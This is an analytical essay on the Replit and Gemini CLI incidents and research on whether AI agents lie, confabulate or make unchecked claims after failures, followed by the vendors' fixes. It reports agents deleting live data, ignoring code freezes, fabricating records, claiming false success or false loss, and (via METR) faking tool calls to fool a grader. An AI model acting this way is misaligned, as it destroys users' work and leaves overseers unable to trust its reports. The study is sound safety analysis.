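A confabulation is a plausible false statement that fills a gap in the speaker's memory or knowledge and is made without any aim to deceive. Doctors use the word for patients with damaged memories who describe events that never happened and believe their own accounts.

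An unchecked assertion is a claim that the agent states as fact without checking it, although it could have done so with a tool call or by opening a document. The claim may be true. It can also be a confabulation, because that term refers to how the agent produced the content, not to whether the agent checked it. A lie can't be a confabulation, because a lie requires an aim to mislead and a confabulation has none.

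Suppose a user tells an agent to email an invoice to a client, and the agent replies that it has. If the mail program returned "address rejected" and the agent reported success to appear competent, it lied. If the program returned nothing and the agent didn't check the outbox, the report was an unchecked assertion, even if the invoice went out. If the user then asks when the client read the invoice and the agent, which has no way to find out, answers "10:42 this morning", it has confabulated.

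### Evidence that would tell them apart

A full record of the session could show that the truth was in the agent's context. That would satisfy much of the belief requirement, but not conclusively, because a model can overlook a line in a long context. The evidence would be stronger if the agent had restated the fact before contradicting it.

*Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) defines deception by language models as requiring both a deceptive intention and a deceptive behaviour. One false report of success reveals little about intention, so evidence of intention has to come from a pattern. If an agent's errors nearly always make its work look better than it is, whereas honest errors would go both ways, a goal becomes a more plausible explanation.

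Signs that an agent is responding to the prospect of being checked are even better evidence of lying, because a liar has a reason to care who is watching. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) cites an example from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR studied transcripts of OpenAI agents that had broken into the company Hugging Face's systems. The agents expected the program that scored them to inspect their transcripts, and they tried out ways of tampering with those transcripts. At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of faked tool calls. Nothing of this kind has emerged from the Replit or Gemini CLI sessions.

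With the full text of a session, engineers could test for sensitivity directly by rerunning the model from just before the false statement, as Wang and colleagues did with harmful commands, and changing one thing at a time. The table lists the expected results.

| Change before the rerun | If the statement was a lie | If the agent confabulated or didn't check |
|---|---|---|
| None | Usually false again | Usually false again |
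| The true fact appears just before the agent's report | Usually still false | Usually true |
| A notice tells the agent that the user will see a log of every command | Usually true | Usually still false |

The notice might prompt an honest agent to check, so the engineers would have to switch off its tools for that version of the test. The test cannot separate confabulation from an unchecked assertion. To tell them apart, the engineers would need a list of the tools and documents available to the agent.

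### Lemkin's argument

Audience Intelligence quotes Lemkin as saying on the 20VC podcast that the agent "lied on purpose." He recorded that episode before he reported the deletion, so if the attribution is right, his strongest accusation was about the invented people and the hidden bugs, not the rollback claim or the agent's confession.

His posts and the podcast together suggest this argument:

1. The agent gave him false information about the data, the state of the app and the tests.
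2. It had invented the data itself, so it had the truth available.
3. It kept doing this after he objected, and the effect was to cover up bugs.
4. An agent that repeatedly states what it has reason to think false, and so covers up its failures, is lying on purpose.

The record supports the first premise, although the claim about tests may have been literally true. The second premise holds for any session in which the agent created the records, but perhaps not for later ones. The third premise is the best part of the argument because repetition after an objection is hard to explain as a stray error.

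The fourth premise is the weak one, because an action can hide a bug without that being its purpose. An agent told to make a page work may, for example, fail to repair the code and fill the page with made-up names. To show that the agent meant to hide the bug, the record would need to include an extra step taken to conceal it, such as removing a "sample data" label before showing Lemkin the page or telling him, when asked, that the people were real. The published material includes no such step.

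Some of the agents' errors made the accidents look worse than they were, which also counts against a general policy of concealment. The Replit agent's invented data and its report that the app was working made its work look better. But its claim that Lemkin's data was beyond recovery exaggerated the damage, as did Gemini CLI's announcement that Gupta's files were lost. An agent protecting its reputation would have had good reason to mention a working restore. Exaggerated remorse could be a way to please an angry user, but it is hard to see how a false report of permanent loss would please anyone.

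*Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) counts a false answer as a lie only if the model knows the correct answer and has an incentive to lie. The researchers supply the incentive in their experiments, for example by having the model play a salesperson who must sell a product no matter what. Replit's instructions to its agent at the time could show whether the agent had a comparable incentive, but they are not in the public record of the incident.

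### The argument for confabulation

Edwards's position rests on the fact that language models write plausible text and have no dependable knowledge of their own abilities. Torsten Volk, an analyst TechTarget interviewed about the Replit case, described the same weakness: "The model does not know what it doesn't know". Confabulation is the natural explanation for any false statements the agents made about their own abilities or those of the systems around them.

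That condition holds only for some of the statements, such as the claim that Replit's rollback did not cover databases and Gemini CLI's claim that it could not search outside the project folder. It does not hold for claims that tests had passed or that files had arrived in a folder. Those were facts about a program and a disk, which an agent could have checked with a command even if it knew little about its own abilities. For such statements, "confabulation" explains the wording of the answer but leaves out the agent's failure to check.

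According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT isn't hallucinating, it's spreading "soft bullshit"*, researchers at the University of Glasgow argue that models making false claims produce "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of speech indifferent to the truth, rather than lies or hallucinations. This comes close to the idea of an unchecked assertion, but it describes how a model produces all its text, so it doesn't distinguish Gemini CLI's accurate report that the project folder was empty from its false report that the data was lost. The agent was also not wholly indifferent, since it checked the old folder after its first move command and corrected what it had missed.

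### Whether a system without intentions can lie

In the Hacker News thread on frontpage, somehnguy wrote that language models "completely lie". Another commenter, johnisgood, replied that to lie is to deceive intentionally, and that intent requires consciousness, goals of one's own, and mental states such as beliefs and desires. The commenter argued that language models have none of these, so they cannot lie and only mimic intent, in the way that a thermostat seems to be "trying" to keep a room warm. James Hendler, a computer scientist at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, made a similar point in *Would AI Lie to You*, a Communications of the ACM article that discusses the Replit case. He said that an AI system "has no desires or intentions" except those that people give it, but he also thought that whether AI lies depends on how lying is defined.

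The weak step is the list of what intent requires. An account of lying doesn't need to mention consciousness, and the definitions researchers apply to models don't. *A Two-Step, Multidimensional Account of Deception in Language Models* (Dung, 2025) sets the minimum for a capacity to deceive as the ability to produce false beliefs in others to achieve one's own goals. Whether a model has its own goals is debatable, but researchers can study that question through its behaviour, which they can't do with consciousness. The thermostat is also a poor comparison, because an agent can tell the user one thing and do something else with its tools, which a thermostat has no way to do.

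A commenter called recursive disagreed, writing, "The distinction about real vs simulated intent doesn't seem useful." The commenter argued that models make false statements, that these can advance an objective, and that people already call that lying. The unstated premises are that the use of the word should depend on the effect on the person misled, and that this effect is the same with or without intent.

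Whether an agent is lying or mistaken makes no difference to the immediate harm. Lemkin would have lost just as much by believing a mistaken "impossible" as by believing a dishonest one. But the distinction does affect how far a user can rely on the same agent to correct its mistake. If Gupta's agent simply hadn't looked, he could have told it to list the desktop or search the disk, and an honest agent would have reported the result. If it had been trying to mislead him, that request would have been useless, and he would have needed evidence that the agent could not write or select.

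When johnisgood asked why a model would want to deceive, recursive answered that companies build these systems in secret and that controlling what they write is worth a lot of money to many parties. The worry that vendors deceive users through their models is fair in general, but it explains these two cases poorly. Neither company gained anything when Replit's agent denied that a working feature of the product existed or when Google's tool falsely confessed to destroying a customer's files.

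Some philosophers don't require intent to deceive for a lie, but even by their definition, the rollback claim was a lie only if the agent represented it as false. The approach of *The MASK Benchmark* could test this without a session log. A researcher could ask the same model, with no accident and no angry user, whether Replit's checkpoints include the database. A consistent yes would mean that its statement to Lemkin contradicted its own belief, while a consistent no would mean that it was mistaken. In either case, the researcher would have to allow for Replit's instructions to the agent, which a researcher outside the company would not have.

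### The main statements compared

The table applies these definitions to the statements from both incidents. "Description" means the description that the surviving record best supports, though that support falls short of proof in several rows.

| Statement | True or false | Evidence available to the agent | Description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit: rollback doesn't cover the database | False | Checkable if it could open the documentation, otherwise out of reach | Unchecked assertion, or confabulation if it had no documentation |
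| Replit: all database versions are destroyed | False | Probably out of reach | Confabulation |
| Replit: the unit tests passed | Unknown, and possibly true but misleading | In context if it ran them, otherwise checkable | Undecided, with a lie possible |
| Replit: the invented people are real contacts | False | In context when it created them, perhaps not later | Undecided, with a lie possible |
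| Replit: almost all systems are working | False | Checkable | Unchecked assertion |
| Gemini CLI: the files are in the new folder on the desktop | Half true, as they had moved but not to the desktop | Checkable | Unchecked assertion, with fair grounds |
| Gemini CLI: the data is lost irreversibly | False | Checkable | Unchecked assertion |

Lemkin's accusation is strongest in the two undecided rows, because the agent probably had the correct information at some point. For the tests, a few lines of log would show whether the results contradicted the agent's report.

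Lemkin found records of made-up people in his app, but no published message shows the agent telling him that those people existed. Under the rule in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that a lie needs a statement, an unlabelled table may deceive its reader without being a lie. The alleged "fake reports" are better candidates for lies because reports consist of statements. But the only one that journalists describe in any detail is the agent's claim that the systems were working, which could have been wrong because the agent hadn't checked.

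The Replit agent's claim about destroyed versions is the clearest confabulation, because the agent probably had no way to check it. Gemini CLI's first report is the weakest case for blame in the table, since a person who saw the same results might well have reported the same thing. Because it claimed success, it is also the statement that most resembles what researchers have measured.

### Tests of what agents report after a failure

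*Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models on 200 tasks that they could not complete as asked, because a tool was broken or missing, or a file was unsuitable or didn't exist. No instruction encouraged dishonesty. GPT-5 then judged whether each final response disclosed the problem. The models included Claude Sonnet 4, which The Stack named as one of the models behind Lemkin's agent, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Gemini CLI used at launch. The table shows how often they failed to disclose the problem.

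| Situation | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4 | Average of 11 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tool for reading a file is broken | 50.0% | 70.0% | 62.5% |
| The agent has no tool for the download | 30.0% | 47.5% | 72.1% |
| The file to download doesn't exist | 52.5% | 60.0% | 60.7% |

When the file they were asked to download did not exist, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote a fake one and passed it off as the download in 52.5% of tasks, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in 45%. An agent counted as honest if it left any hint that the file was synthetic. The result is the nearest experimental parallel to the invented people in Lemkin's database, and it shows that the same family of models would fabricate content without pressure from a user.

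In some runs, the logs show that the agent had the correct information in its context. One agent searching for a drug dose recorded "Dose found: None" and then gave the user a specific dose. Guo and colleagues call this deception but say it can arise without any objective to deceive, because training rewards answers that look complete and tool errors reach the model as weak signals. Three of the models stayed silent about problems much less often when told to report them and not to guess, but did not stop doing so entirely. For one model, the rate fell from 77.5% to 30%.

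Their definition compares two judgments of the same task. Let *g* be the user's goal, *τ* the full record of what the agent did and *R* its final report. A function *Φ* gives 1 for success and 0 for failure. Upward deception occurs when

Φ(*R*, *g*) > Φ(*τ*, *g*),

which is only possible when the report looks like success (1) and the record shows failure (0). Gemini CLI's report that it had moved the files to the new folder meets this definition. The Replit agent's claim that the data was unrecoverable can't, because it reads as a failure, and the left-hand side is then 0. A measure built to catch false success passes over false despair.

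Other studies show that whether a model responds honestly after a failure depends heavily on how the failure appears to it. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) sent Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small Google model, 688 requests for facts that only a tool could supply, and made the tool return nothing usable. Under ordinary instructions, 14.1% of the responses were dishonest, which the study defined as asserting a value the model didn't have or giving a false reason for withholding one. The rate was zero when the tool returned an explicit error, 8.1% when it returned an empty result, and 45.3% when it returned "ok" with the value blacked out.

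*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) found a similar pattern with real files and small databases. Four agents ended with a confident wrong answer in 17.3% of 2,100 runs with a planned fault. The rate was 38.3% when the fault returned only part of the data and 15.3% when the operating system refused permission. Most of the other runs with refused permission ended in an honest report of failure. In 91% of the runs where a fault returned partial or corrupted data, the agent repeated the faulty call at most once.

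The same study ran something close to the test for sensitivity by adding an instruction to report missing data and never invent values. The instruction lowered the rate of false answers from 15% to 6% when a permission was refused, but brought no improvement when the data was partial (38% without the instruction, 40% with it). An instruction to be honest can change how an agent reports a problem it has noticed, but it can't help when the agent hasn't noticed one.

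In Gupta's case, `mkdir` apparently returned nothing that looked like a failure. An agent that received such a result was much more likely to proceed as though the command had worked than one that received "Access is denied". The experiments support "unchecked assertion" as an ordinary explanation of Gemini CLI's first report, but they cannot establish what happened in one session. Gemini CLI's mistake was also more understandable than those of the agents in these tests, because `mkdir` normally returns nothing when it works.

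Models can also misreport a failure when the error is visible to them. In *Failure-Transparent Agents*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026) showed six models a failed tool call and had people score 3,600 responses. With no special instructions, 22.8% of responses claimed a success that the evidence didn't support. A general instruction to be transparent reduced this to 9.3%, and a required form with fields for status, evidence, limitation and next action reduced it to 0.8%. In the first three models tested, the rate of false claims reached up to 85% when the user demanded a choice between fixed options, and was close to zero under neutral wording. Lemkin's exact prompts are missing from the record, so nobody can tell which of these conditions his session resembled.

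Agents also misreport work when nothing is broken. Smyth and colleagues asked 12 models to review sets of files that fitted in their context windows, and ran the commercial models in their makers' command-line tools. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file entirely unread. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, it either claimed a full review or didn't mention the gap. The explicit claims contradicted tool records in the agent's own context, so this study is closer to the unit-test accusation than a broken-tool test is. Smyth and colleagues define overclaiming without reference to intent and leave open why it happens, though they suggest that training may reward the appearance of finished work.

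Evidence from ordinary use is more limited. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) examined 20,574 real sessions with coding agents and, according to Smyth and colleagues, found that inaccurate self-reports made up 22.58% of the breakdowns between agent and developer. The study counted a breakdown only when the developer corrected the agent or objected, so the figure omits users who believed a false report, as Gupta did when the agent told him his files were gone.

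None of these studies measured how often an agent wrongly declares data unrecoverable, which was the most harmful false claim in both incidents. Kaynar and colleagues score any report that data is unavailable as an honest failure, even though every task had another route to the answer. Under that rule, Gemini CLI's "I have lost your data" could have counted as honest. Sethi and colleagues come closest, with a category for agents that withhold an answer and blame a limit they don't have. Such refusals made up at most 1.74% of responses to the 688 requests under any of the instructions tested. But their model was given a description of its tool, while the Replit agent may have had no documentation for the feature it denied.

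## What Replit and Google changed afterwards

After an agent destroys a user's data, its vendor can limit the damage the agent can do by keeping it away from live data or saving copies. The vendor can also make the agent's account of the damage more accurate by giving it documentation to consult or making it inspect the system before it reports. These measures address separate problems. Without access to Lemkin's production database, an agent could still have told him that the unit tests had passed. Describing Replit's rollback correctly would not necessarily have stopped it from emptying the tables.

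Replit announced or promised half a dozen measures within about two weeks of the deletion, but only one concerned the accuracy of what the agent told users. There is no public record of Google responding to Gupta's loss.

### Masad's post of 20 July 2025

Masad replied on X two days after Lemkin made the deletion public. In the version that LatestLY pieced together, he admitted the deletion and listed remedies. Over the weekend, Replit had begun giving apps separate databases for development and production. The Stack quotes him as saying that staging environments, where developers test a new version before releasing it to users, were "in the works". He also mentioned the one-click restore, the forced documentation search, and a planning or chat-only mode that Replit was working on.

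NDTV called Masad's post an apology, but in the passages it quotes, he admits the fault and offers compensation without saying sorry. He promised Lemkin a refund "for the trouble" and a post-mortem "to determine exactly what happened". No published account confirms that Lemkin received the refund.

No post-mortem appears to have followed either failure. The nearest thing is a 589-word Replit blog post of 29 July, summarised in *Doubling down on our commitment to secure vibe coding* on Plushcap, a site that condenses companies' blogs. According to the summary, the post mentioned Lemkin's case and listed new features. The summary does not explain why the agent ran the command or why it told Lemkin that recovery was impossible.

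Replit's changelog *August 1, 2025* (2025) announced documentation access for the agent and a redesigned database pane that makes the development and production databases easier to tell apart. The table sorts the measures from those two weeks.

| Measure | Status | Kind of remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Separate development and production databases | Launched in beta on 21 July | Limits damage |
| Staging environments | Promised on 20 July | Limits damage |
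| One-click restore | Already existed | Limits damage |
| Planning or chat-only mode | Promised on 20 July, released later | Limits damage |
| New database pane | Announced on 1 August | Limits damage, by making users less likely to edit the wrong database |
| Documentation for the agent | Promised on 20 July, announced on 1 August | Improves the agent's account |

### Keeping the agent away from live data

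When development and live data shared one database, a developer who added a column while building an app didn't have to add it again to the live version. Plushcap's *Building Production-ready Apps with Automated Database Migrations on Replit*, a summary of a Replit post by Joe Thom, describes the trade-off as simpler changes but riskier releases.

According to Plushcap's *Introducing a safer way to Vibe Code with Replit Databases*, only new apps got two databases at first, and Replit planned to move existing apps automatically later. An existing project like Lemkin's would therefore not have been covered on the first day. Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* linked the launch to the backlash over his case. It also repeated the agent's false claim about rollback, saying the agent had deleted the database "without warning or rollback".

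SaaStr said that separate databases would have prevented the deletion. That is correct if Lemkin's records would have been in the production database while the agent worked in the development one. But someone who adds real contacts to an app before publishing it may have them only in the development database, which the agent can still change.

According to Replit's 2026 documentation, the agent cannot modify the production database. It can change the structure of the development database, and Replit applies those changes to production when the user publishes the app. The publishing tool first flags changes that could remove data, lets the user test the app on a temporary copy, and waits for approval.

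Even with separate development and production databases, the agent can still affect live data indirectly. Suppose it renames a column from `phone` to `mobile` in the development database. When the user publishes, Replit asks whether this is a rename. If the user doesn't confirm that it is, the production database loses the old column and every phone number in it. A user who doesn't read code will probably ask the agent how to answer, so the safety of the data then depends on the accuracy of the agent's advice, which separating the databases doesn't improve.

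Users can also undo the separation between the development and production databases. In *No longer a way to keep PROD and DEV databases in sync*, a thread on Replit's forum, one user accepted the reasons for the separation but found it "honestly a little annoying" and asked for the old arrangement back. Another suggested pointing the live app at the development database. A third replied that this worked, at least with a database hosted by Neon, and proposed asking the agent to write a script that pushes development data to production.

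The restriction also covers only the database that Replit manages. Replit warns that an app may use a different database if the user has stored its connection details in the project. An agent that can read those details could presumably change that database too.

Plushcap's *Defense in Depth* summarises a Replit post about running each user's development environment in its own isolated container, another way to limit damage. This mainly protects users from one another. It would not have saved Lemkin's data, because the agent and the database belonged to the same project.

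### Documentation and the false rollback claim

In his post, Masad promised to force a documentation search, but Replit's later descriptions of the fix were weaker. Plushcap's summary of the 29 July post describes an improved ability to consult documentation before responding, and according to the 1 August changelog, the agent "now has access to Replit Docs". Access lets the agent search the documentation but doesn't guarantee that it will. SaaStr's phrase "mandatory access" could mean either a forced search or access alone.

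The changelog also bears on what the agent could have known in July. If the agent gained access to the relevant documents only around 1 August, Masad was probably right that it lacked them when it misled Lemkin. But it may have been able to reach them through web search. Plushcap's *July 2025 Summaries* (2025) shows that Replit announced web search for its agent on 1 July, which users could turn on for individual requests. Replit promoted it again on 14 July as a way for the agent to fill gaps in its knowledge, including by finding technical documentation. The page explaining that rollback covered databases was public, so the agent could have found it if web search was on during Lemkin's session.

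A search of the documentation could have corrected the agent's statement that rollback didn't cover databases. It couldn't have shown whether recovery was possible in a particular project or whether the agent had destroyed the saved versions, because documentation describes the feature only in general. None of Replit's announcements from those weeks mentions a tool that would let the agent list those versions.

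Replit's documentation also would not have helped with the agent's other false or doubtful statements, because it does not cover whether Lemkin's unit tests had passed, whether his app was working or whether the people in his database existed.

### What Lemkin thought was still missing

On 18 July, Lemkin wrote that he would never trust Replit again. According to Tom's Hardware, he replied to Masad's post with "Mega improvements - love it!" He told Fortune that the changes were "good, important steps on a journey", but that apps built this way weren't yet ready for many commercial uses.

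SaaStr's article gives a fuller assessment. It lists five problems and describes most of them as addressed. The article appeared on Lemkin's site, but he may not have written all of it, because it switches between "our" database and "his".

| Problem | Replit's response | SaaStr's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Development and production shared a database | Separate databases | Would have prevented the deletion |
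| The agent broke code freezes | Planning-only mode | Partly addressed, but still no enforceable freeze |
| The agent made false claims about recovery | Access to documentation | Agent would "presumably" describe recovery accurately |
| The agent lacked documentation | Access to documentation | Might prevent similar misinformation |
| Users couldn't plan without risking changes | Planning-only mode | Would have let Lemkin ask questions during the freeze |

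The hedges in the third and fourth rows are appropriate because SaaStr described what the fix should do and reported no test of it.

Masad had promised only a mode in which users could talk to the agent without risking their code. Tom's Hardware overstated this when it told readers that a code freeze should now "actually stick". Replit later released the mode as Plan Mode. In an announcement excerpted by the news aggregator PulseAugur, Replit describes Plan Mode as a space for discussion that doesn't start any changes to the code, and renames the ordinary mode Build mode.

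A user can imitate a freeze by staying in Plan Mode, but the protection ends when anyone switches the project back to Build mode. An enforced freeze would apply in every mode, with the harness refusing any tool call that changes files or data until the user lifted the freeze. Lemkin's freeze probably consisted of instructions that the model could fail to follow. SaaStr concluded that a true freeze had been impossible on Replit and remained a problem for all vibe-coding platforms.

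SaaStr also asked for a log of every decision, code change and release the agent makes. Such a log would do little to prevent damage, but it would let a user check the agent's account against an independent record.

### Rollback and restore in 2026

Separating the databases changed what a rollback does. The checkpoint rollback that rescued Lemkin's data no longer restores live data.

Two pages of Replit's documentation differ on whether a rollback restores the development database by default. On *Checkpoints and Rollbacks*, Replit states that rollbacks leave the database unchanged unless the user selects an extra option to include the development database. On a page about restoring databases, which appears to be newer, Replit states that a rollback restores the files, the development database and the agent's memory together. On both pages, Replit states that production data needs a separate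 restore.

To restore a production database, the owner opens its settings and chooses a moment to return to. This feature, which Replit calls point-in-time recovery, is on by default and covers the last seven days, though the owner can shorten that window to as little as six hours or turn the feature off. Users on paid plans can also schedule a daily backup. The restore replaces the live data, and Replit warns that the owner can afterwards restore to an earlier moment but not a later one. Someone who picks a moment four hours too early may therefore lose four hours of good records.

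These features all limit damage, but rollback may make the agent's account of a failure worse. It also returns the agent's memory to the checkpoint, which can remove the record of whatever went wrong afterwards. If a user rolled back and then asked what happened, the agent would no longer have the failed commands in its context, but it could still write a fluent explanation. It is therefore better to ask for an account before rolling back, and better still to save a copy of the conversation.

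Replit also now lets the agent read the production database of most apps through a read replica, a copy that stays up to date but accepts no changes. This could improve the agent's accounts of what happened. If a user reports missing customers, the agent can safely count the rows in the live table. Replit notes that recent changes can take a moment to appear, so a count made seconds after a deletion might still include the deleted rows.

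### Would an agent answering from memory mislead users more now?

An agent that answered from memory in 2026 would probably get Replit's rollback wrong more often than one in July 2025, because the rules are now more complicated and much of the text about them predates the changes. Its mistakes would also be different. Press reports of Lemkin's case repeated that the rollback had worked, and many quoted Masad on the one-click restore, so a model trained on them may well tell a user that rolling back will recover a live database. The table compares four answers an agent might give about lost production data.

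| Agent's answer | Lemkin's project in July 2025 | A published app with separate databases in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| "Rollback does not cover the database" | False | True of the production database |
| "Roll back to a checkpoint and the data will return" | True | False |
| "The data cannot be restored" | False | Usually false, if the loss is recent and the recovery settings are unchanged |
| "You can restore production to any moment in the past week" | Broadly true, by Soto's account of Neon's history | True by default, but false if the owner has shortened the window or turned it off |

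The first row is close to what the agent told Lemkin. That statement misled him in 2025, but it would now accurately describe checkpoint rollback. An agent that had learned from his case to correct it would give the wrong answer in the second row.

A user who acts on a false promise of recovery soon discovers the error, unlike one who believes a false claim that recovery is impossible, but the promise still does harm. The rollback undoes recent work on the code and uses up part of the recovery window. An owner with a six-hour window who spends the afternoon trying checkpoints could lose the chance to restore the data.

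Searching the documentation should help the agent with the first two rows, since both of Replit's pages state that production needs a separate restore. The last two rows depend on settings the owner chose for that database, so to answer them reliably, the agent would also need to read those settings or ask the owner to open them.

The barrier around production may also lead an agent to repeat the old mistake of wrongly calling a restore impossible. An agent that can't modify the production database presumably can't restore it either, and if it tries and is refused, it could report that no one can. Gemini CLI made a similar mistake when it cited the limits on its own access and then told Gupta that his data was lost.

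### Google and issue 4586

Google, which had not responded to Mashable, seems to have stayed silent afterwards. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178*, which covers Gupta's bug report, issue 4586, lists no response from the company. Nobody appears to have written on Google's behalf in frontpage's copy of the Hacker News thread. Google's staff may have replied on the issue itself, but neither the press coverage nor the incident databases quote a reply.

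The only claim that Google acted is the OECD monitor's mention of urgent patches. Its summary lists "improper command validation", a flaw in how a tool decides whether a command may run. Stricter validation would probably have allowed the `mkdir` and `move` commands that Gupta's request required, and it would not have shown the agent where the files had gone. No evidence connects the patches to his case.

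Gemini CLI has changed in other ways since, though no published source links the changes to Gupta's case. If garbled quotation marks in `cmd.exe` sent his files to `C:\`, the switch to PowerShell for Windows commands should prevent the same accident. It limits damage but does not make the agent more likely to check a result before reporting it. Google's *Gemini CLI release notes* for version 0.54.0, dated 6 August 2026, include changes to the project's automated handling of code contributions and bug reports, which neither limit damage nor make the agent more likely to check its results.

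The commenter daxfohl thought Gemini CLI's optional sandbox wouldn't have helped on its own, because the files had disappeared from inside the project folder. The commenter also wanted a reliable way to undo any sequence of changes. Gupta later found the files in `C:\`, which weakens the argument about the sandbox, since one that blocked writes outside the project folder would have prevented the moves.

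A sandbox might also have led to a more accurate report, because the agent would have received an explicit error, and the model Sethi and colleagues tested handled that kind of failure honestly.

daxfohl's second suggestion would have helped whatever had gone wrong. A harness that recorded each move and could reverse it would have put the files back when Gupta asked, without the agent having to work out where they were.

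Another commenter, theshrike79, complained that Gemini CLI would start making changes even when asked only to plan, unless told not to in capital letters. The commenter wanted a low-level switch to stop it from editing or running anything. Lemkin wanted something similar from a code freeze, and the switch would have to work in the harness for the same reason.

Of the changes, hooks come closest to addressing both the lost files and the false report. A hook is a user's own script that the harness runs at a set point, such as before or after a tool call. Google's *Gemini CLI changelog* records a change that lets a hook stop the agent. A user could write one that lists the parent folder after every `mkdir` and halts the agent if the new folder is missing. This read-after-write check wouldn't depend on the model to run it. It would have stopped the agent before it moved any files, and if the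 harness also passed the script's message to the model, the agent would have had an accurate reason to give Gupta. But someone has to write the script, so the check would protect users like Gupta only if Google built it in and turned it on by default.
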